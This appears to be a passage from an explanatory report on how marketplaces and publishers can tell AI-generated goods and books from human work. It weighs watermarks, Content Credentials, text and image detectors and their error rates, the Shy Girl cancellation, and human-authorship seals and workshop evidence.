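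| AI listings that generators marked | Marks that survive | Chance that a listing with no mark is AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 35% |
| 90% | 30% | 33% |
| 60% | 90% | 23% |
| 90% | 90% | 11% |

Getting more generators to add marks barely helps if shops then destroy them. The last row shows the future that the EU rules are meant to bring about, in which a missing mark would be useful evidence that an item is not AI-generated. A dishonest seller can pick a generator that adds no mark, so for the listings buyers worry about most, a missing mark would be weaker evidence and the chance that the item is AI-generated would be higher than the table implies.

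The audits support the same caution. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which proposes a fuller system of credits for AI content, cites the September findings and concludes that a missing label isn't enough to rule out AI. The experiments on partial labelling suggest that shoppers may well assume unlabelled content isn't AI-generated.

A detected watermark doesn't show how much AI contributed. OpenAI says its tool looks for signs that its products *processed* a file, so a painting that ChatGPT only cleaned up may carry the same watermark as a picture it generated. The signed metadata could distinguish the two, but it is more likely than the watermark to have been lost. Young and colleagues also warn of attacks that make authentic work look synthetic. A competitor might try one against an honest artist, so a marketplace that removed listings because of a watermark alone would sometimes punish the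 wrong person.

### Whether people notice and understand the signs

Most shoppers won't run a checker, so they depend on whatever label a site puts beside the picture. C2PA has designed a small "Cr" icon for this purpose, and clicking it opens a panel with the file's history. In its guidance, C2PA tells publishers to explain the icon in plain language because most people won't know it yet.

The "Cr" icon is also easy to misread. It shows only that a picture has Content Credentials, which can record that a camera took it or that AI generated it. Someone who sees the icon on AI pictures on LinkedIn and concludes that it means "made by AI" would wrongly suspect a potter's genuine photograph. The EU's "AI" sign doesn't have this problem.

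In an experiment that Feng and colleagues published in 2023, 595 people in the US and Britain saw social media posts with records of where the pictures came from. The records made them trust deceptive pictures less, as intended. But when a record was incomplete or invalid, some people also stopped believing honest pictures. Participants tended to confuse the reliability of the record with the reliability of the picture. A shopper could likewise distrust a real photograph of a mug because its record broke when the seller cropped it, or trust a false description because the picture has an intact record.

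Placement affects whether people see a label. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that Instagram showed only 60% of its AI labels on the post itself, and YouTube 82%. The rest were in the description, one or two clicks away. Some posts had only the small Gemini symbol that Google's generator puts in the corner, which an average viewer may not connect with AI. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* gave participants four seconds per face and notes that people scrolling through feeds and search results spend less time than that on each item. Shoppers browsing Etsy listings probably do too.

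Studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that social media users generally value AI labels and want them on all AI content, but that many are confused about what the labels mean. Nobody appears to have tested whether shoppers notice a Content Credentials icon on a product page, or whether it changes what they buy.

### The marketplace as the first reader

People who defend markings can accept most of this and reply that buyers were never supposed to read them. The EU requires the markings so that software can detect AI content, and the obvious place to run that software is wherever the content gets published. A marketplace receives the seller's file before it makes the smaller copies, so it can check every upload automatically and put a plain label where shoppers will see it. Gowal and colleagues designed their watermark detector to run quickly because they expect detectors to check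 most of what people share on the web. Since July 2026, OpenAI has let other companies connect its checker to their own software.

Suppose 80% of the marks in the invented marketplace are still in the file when the seller uploads it. By checking files at upload, the marketplace would find 192 of the 400 AI listings, instead of the 72 whose marks survive to the public page. It could label all 192 without asking the sellers, even if a seller had hoped to hide the use of AI. The chance that an unlabelled listing was AI-generated would fall from 35% to about 26%. That is still too high for buyers to rely on a missing label, because the marketplace can't find marks that generators never added.

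*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' policies, found nine platforms that say they look for metadata or Content Credentials. They include Pinterest and two sites where artists show their work, Behance and DeviantArt. DeviantArt is the closest to a shop, since artists can also sell their work there. The audits show how far practice can fall short of these policies. Pinterest missed a third of the AI files it received in March.

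No large marketplace outside China appears to use watermarks or signed metadata to label goods for shoppers. Adobe Stock's label depends on contributors ticking a box. In October, Etsy promised stronger detection tools, but Morton's account of the new rules includes nothing about reading watermarks or Content Credentials. A marketplace could still read these markings without telling buyers. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data for internal purposes without always showing it to users. If Etsy does this, it might use the data to pick listings for review.

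Marketplaces have some reason to hesitate, because labels can reduce sales and marketplaces earn money from each sale. Detectors also make mistakes. If Etsy ran one with a 0.1% error rate over 100 million human-made pictures, it would put a false AI label on about 100,000 of them. It could set a stricter threshold, which would miss more AI work, or leave doubtful cases unlabelled, as Gowal and colleagues suggest. It would also need a way for sellers to object. Of the platforms in the policy study, only Pinterest and Vimeo offered an appeal to people whose own work had received an AI label. YouTube has since let creators remove a label that its internal detection system added to a video, but not one based on more reliable signals. If a marketplace did the same, an illustrator could remove a label that a detector had put on her fox picture, but a seller whose file still carried ChatGPT's signed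 record could not remove the label.

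## Detectors, certificates and other proof of human work

A marketplace still has to judge goods that carry neither a watermark nor a signed record. It can run a detector, which estimates from the content alone whether AI made it, or ask the seller for evidence that a person did.

### How detectors work

Pangram, the detector used in both studies of Kindle books, is a neural network trained on examples of human and AI text to tell them apart. Its developers also look for human texts that it wrongly flags as AI and retrain it on those. Originality.ai, another commercial detector, was similarly trained on labelled examples.

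GPTZero measures how predictable a text is. Its "perplexity" score rises when the words are harder for a language model to predict, and its "burstiness" score rises when predictability varies more through the text. AI text tends to be consistently predictable, but so is some human writing. Romance novelists, for example, wrote sentences like "her heart raced as he stepped closer" long before ChatGPT, and a language model could predict most of those words.

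Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, calls his detector essentially a black box that can't explain in detail why it flagged a text, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. An accused author therefore gets a score without reasons she could rebut.

Image detectors look for traces that generators leave in the pixels, such as odd relations between neighbouring pixels or unusual patterns in the fine detail. *AIGI-26* (2026) reports that these traces change with each generation of tools and become fainter. It collected pictures from 26 recent generators because older test sets were out of date.

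### What independent tests found

Epoch AI, a research institute, tested three text detectors in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 authors and predated ChatGPT. Three leading models wrote the AI passages, some from a short prompt and some from five passages by an author whose style they were told to imitate.

| Result | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
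| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| AI passages missed, short prompt | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| AI passages missed, imitating an author | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 mistakes were in fiction, where it flagged about one human passage in ten. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which ranks seven detectors, also found that Originality.ai leans towards calling text AI-generated. Imitation fooled the detectors mostly in scientific writing. In fiction, Pangram missed only one imitation in 99.

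Older and cheaper tools do far worse. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) summarises tests by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, in which Pangram made almost no errors but an open-source detector misclassified up to 78% of human text. The commercial detectors also lost accuracy on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, so they are of little use for short listing descriptions.

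A seller can also train a model to write less like a machine. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had models write excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of famous authors. When the models worked from instructions and examples, Pangram caught 97% of the excerpts. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on an author's complete works, Pangram caught 3% and GPTZero caught none. Tuning a model and generating enough text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author. Pangram may catch more now. But a novelist with a long backlist could tune a model on her own books, and a store that relied on detectors would probably take the result for her own writing.

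"Humanizers," software that rewrites text to escape detection, can also defeat AI detectors. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran 642 abstracts of academic papers through Pangram and GPTZero. Neither detector flagged any original abstract from 2013 to 2015. After a model polished human-written abstracts, the detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of them, depending on the detector and the period. After a humanizer rewrote the AI versions, the detectors flagged fewer than 4%.

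Because Amazon's rule exempts AI-assisted text, a store that used these scores to enforce it would accuse many authors who had complied. It would also miss authors who had paid for a humanizer.

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) examines plot instead of prose. It compares 10,272 human short stories with stories that five models wrote from matching prompts. The models tended to spell out their themes and keep to a single tidy plot, while people wrote more flashbacks and more morally ambiguous choices. A classifier that used only such features scored 93.2% on a standard measure of accuracy, and it did about as well after the researchers edited the stories' style. This is promising for novels, because a humanizer that changes words leaves the plot alone. But the classifier would still mislabel too many human books for a store to act on it alone. It could also flag a book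 whose author took the plot from AI but wrote every sentence herself, which Amazon's rule treats as AI-assisted rather than AI-generated.

Images are harder to judge. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated as evidence about public events, along with 638 genuine photos. All ten image detectors did worse than their averages on older tests. At least three quarters of the detectors classified 37% of the AI images as real. Most detectors also missed small AI edits to genuine photos. Results may differ for art prints, but these figures suggest that Etsy is unlikely to be able to identify a convincing fake photo of a crocheted cow.

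### A million human books

If a store sells a million books written by people and runs a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human work, it will mislabel 10,000 of those books as AI-generated.

A flag is more reliable when the store carries more AI books. If the store also has 250,000 AI books and the detector catches 90% of them, it correctly flags 225,000, and only about 4% of all its flags are wrong. If the store has 10,000 AI books, the detector correctly flags 9,000, and more than half of its flags are wrong. A publisher that receives few AI manuscripts should therefore doubt a flag more than Amazon should.

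The best detectors probably make fewer mistakes than that, though nobody can be sure how many fewer. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* reports a false positive rate of 0.004% on academic essays, but the company's developers have reported 0.04% elsewhere.

| False-positive rate | Where it comes from | Authors accused per million human books |
|---|---|---|
| 9.7% | Originality.ai on fiction, Epoch AI | 97,000 |
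| 1% | The example above | 10,000 |
| 0.51% | Turnitin's own figure for academic writing | 5,100 |
| 0.004% | Pangram's own figure for essays | 40 |

Epoch AI found that Pangram wrongly flagged none of 495 human passages, but that sample is too small to confirm the last row. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.6% of human passages would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of the same result, and that error rate would mean 6,000 false accusations. A whole book gives a detector more text than a 500-word passage, so the true rate for novels may be lower.

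The false positive rate also rises when a store tries to catch partial use of AI. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "mixed" as well as human or AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays from before ChatGPT and found very few false "AI" labels. Counting GPTZero's "mixed" labels as AI use and accepting its low-confidence results multiplied its false positives by about ten. But a store needs those labels to find AI drafts that people have heavily edited.

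A second detector doesn't settle whether AI wrote a text either. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI, and GPTZero labelled 108 of them human. Whether or not Pangram was right, a writer accused because of its label would have about a one in five chance of GPTZero labelling the article human.

### *Shy Girl*

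Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. It drew good early reviews and thousands of ratings, according to The Washington Times (2026). Hachette released it in Britain that November and planned an American edition for the following spring. Publishers Weekly (2026) reports that readers had been complaining for months about the novel's prose and lack of depth.

In March 2026 the New York Times brought Hachette evidence that AI had written much of a horror novel it published. A day later Hachette cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one, according to Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* (2026). Glynn's *Publisher cancels horror novel's release over AI claims* reports that the British edition had sold almost 2,000 copies. Russell and colleagues report that about 78% of the book was detected as AI-written.

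Ballard denies using AI to write the novel. She told the New York Times that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version used AI, according to For Reading Addicts' *Publisher pulls horror novel amid AI claims* (2026).

Ballard's account and the detected share could both be accurate. A detector estimates how a text was produced, so it would give the same score whether she or her editor had used a chatbot. The difference matters a great deal to her reputation. A dated copy of the manuscript from before the edit would be better evidence of who used the chatbot than any score.

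Her account also exposes a weakness in disclosure rules. An author whose editor secretly uses AI will answer a store's question honestly and wrongly.

### People whom detectors wrongly flag

Human writing that some detector labels AI-generated is easy to find. The Authors Guild ran ten of its own articles from 2020 to 2022 through five detectors. Pangram scored all ten at 0% AI, while Sidekicker scored them all at 71% or more. A Search Engine Journal writer (2026) tested his own article from July 2021, which one tool rated 86% human and another 76% AI. The novelist Ginger (2026) got similarly contradictory results for a paragraph he had written himself.

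These writers lost nothing because they were testing the tools, but Adobe Stock rejected a contributor's hand-drawn ribbon banners as unmarked AI. The contributor could resubmit them with a statement that no generator was involved. Amazon lets authors appeal when it removes a book, and Etsy is extending appeals to more kinds of removal. If a publisher drops an author, her rights depend on her contract. The Guild wants publishers to disclose how they test manuscripts and to let authors defend themselves before the publishers make a decision.

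Accusers may also be relying on a bad tool. Workado advertised its AI detector as 98% accurate, but the FTC's consumer protection director said in April 2025 that it "did no better than a coin toss." According to the agency's complaint, Workado told customers it had developed the detector on varied material such as blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing.

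The FTC finalized its order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado must have reliable evidence for any accuracy claim, keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the order and report to the agency for several years. Each breach of the order could cost it up to $53,088. These terms do not help writers whom Workado's customers had already accused.

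The case is also a reason for caution about tools that work on essays or novels. None of the text tests above included crochet patterns, so a detector's accuracy on fiction is little evidence of whether it could be used to enforce Etsy's ban on AI-generated instructions.

### Promises and seals

The Authors Guild's Human Authored programme lets authors put a mark on books with human-written text. It opened to members in January 2025 and to other authors with books published in the US in March 2026. Members pay nothing and others pay $10 a title. The Guild checks the author's identity but doesn't test the text for AI, because it knows of no truly reliable test, according to its *Human Authored FAQ*.

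To use the Authors Guild's mark, an author signs a licence promising that AI generated no more than a trivial amount of the text. AI may correct spelling, but having a model rewrite whole sentences disqualifies the book, so the mark is stricter than Amazon's rule. An author who lies risks claims for breach of contract, trademark infringement and possibly consumer fraud. The Guild also limits authors to ten titles a year without special permission and keeps a searchable public register. By the March 2026 launch, members had put the mark on "thousands of books."

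Jane Friedman, who found impostor books under her name in 2023, doesn't think an author's promise amounts to certification. She worries less about scammers than about established authors who aren't candid about their AI use or think their own use doesn't count. She sees no evidence yet that readers value the certification mark.

Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, replied that most authors are honest and that few would risk damages of hundreds of thousands of dollars for a voluntary seal. The Authors Guild's FAQ adds that publishers also rely on authors' signed promises. That is a fair defence of the contract, but the threat of damages depends on the Guild discovering and proving the lie, the same problem as with *Shy Girl*. Rasenberger says any lawsuit would cost six figures or more, so one case would use up the fees from at least 10,000 titles.

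Some pledges turn out to be false. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* describes a cover artist who swore that a picture involved no AI when it did. The post examines another seal, the Authenticity Initiative, which cost $50 a year and also relied on a pledge.

Other schemes examine the work. Verify My Writing gives a seal to texts that score at least 95 out of 100 for human writing on Pangram. An author could get the seal for AI-generated text by using a fine-tuned model or a humanizer, and an honest author could be refused it because she let software polish her prose. Books by People, a British start-up, certifies publishers after reviewing their editorial process and analysing texts, according to Publishers Weekly (2025). A publisher that has watched a novel develop through several drafts has better evidence of how it was written than a detector provides, though Hachette acquired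 *Shy Girl* after Ballard had published it.

### Evidence of making

Evidence from the workshop costs sellers little if they collect it as they go.

| Evidence | Who checks it | Cost to the seller | How someone could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the seller at work | Buyers, or the store | Time to film | Film one item and sell others, or generate the video |
| Layered project files or sketches | A client, or the store after a complaint | Storage, and showing private work | Build layers around an AI picture, or trace it |
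| Drafts and revision history | A publisher, or a store on appeal | Storage | Retype or fake the drafts |
| Photograph of the real item | The store and buyers | Making the item first | Steal or generate the photograph |

The last of these is the most widely used, since Etsy now requires it for most physical goods. It protects buyers from listings for objects that don't exist, but it can't show who designed the print on a mug. Nobody seems to have counted how many sellers post videos or keep their files.

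Project files are more useful for settling a dispute. In November 2026 the publisher Tor withdrew the cover of *This Crown Will Not Rule Me*, by the fantasy author Ilona Andrews, after confirming that its art involved generative AI. Two artists had raised concerns in Instagram comments. Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI* (2026) reports that both the author's and the artist's contracts banned generative AI. Andrews now plans to ask for the project files of every painting she commissions.

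Drafts are weaker evidence of authorship than writers tend to assume. One commenter on Friedman's article, who sells a rival tool that records the writing process, said every writer he had asked would rely on drafts as proof, although people can fake revisions. He is right that a chatbot can write a clumsy first draft as easily as a polished final one.

### Separating permission to sell from certification

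Under the proposal Andrei Hagiu described to Sataua, Etsy would not need to inspect most sellers and could focus on those who want to call their goods handmade.

Checking only the sellers who apply for a certificate would cost far less than checking everyone. If a workshop inspection costs $50, inspecting all of Etsy's nearly six million sellers would cost almost $300 million. If 1% applied, inspecting them would cost about $3 million. A potter who sells 500 mugs a year could cover her $50 with ten cents from each mug. Someone who sells 20 fox prints a year at $4 would have to add $2.50 to each, so she probably wouldn't apply, even if she paints the originals herself. A seller could also pass the inspection and switch to AI the next week, so inspections would need repeating.

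Artisans Cooperative, an artist-run marketplace, instead makes verification part of selling there. It surveyed its users on what "handmade" means and drew up a flow chart for checking whether an item qualifies (Artisans Cooperative, 2023). In a woodworker's account of joining, published in *Artisans Cooperative*, Wallace (2026) explains that the test draws on the designer David Pye's "workmanship of risk," in which the maker could ruin the piece at any moment. Tools that a person guides by hand pass, while laser cutters and computer-controlled routers generally don't. The test is clear for a table, but on its own it would also allow a hand-painted copy of an AI-generated fox.

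### Which mistake does more harm

A person falsely accused of using AI can lose a contract, a shop or her reputation. A false certificate harms many buyers, each of whom may pay $40 for a print she would have valued at $10. It also hurts honest artists, because buyers who learn of the fraud will pay less for certified work. But a deceived buyer who finds out can ask for a refund, while a falsely accused author can't easily recover a cancelled book deal.

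Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution decide how many false accusations it will tolerate and compare detectors on that basis. The institution can also treat a flag as a reason to ask for evidence, as Karr and colleagues recommend for universities. In the store with a million human books and 250,000 AI books, the detector flagged 10,000 of the human books and 225,000 of the AI books. If the store asked for drafts and 95% of the wrongly flagged authors could produce convincing ones, 500 would lose their books instead of 10,000. If a fifth of the people selling flagged AI books could fake drafts, 45,000 more AI books would stay on sale.

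For romances, that seems like a good tradeoff, since a reader who unknowingly buys an AI novel is harmed less than an author who loses her livelihood. A false seal deserves a harsher response than a missing disclosure, because the author chose to make the claim and buyers may have paid extra for it.
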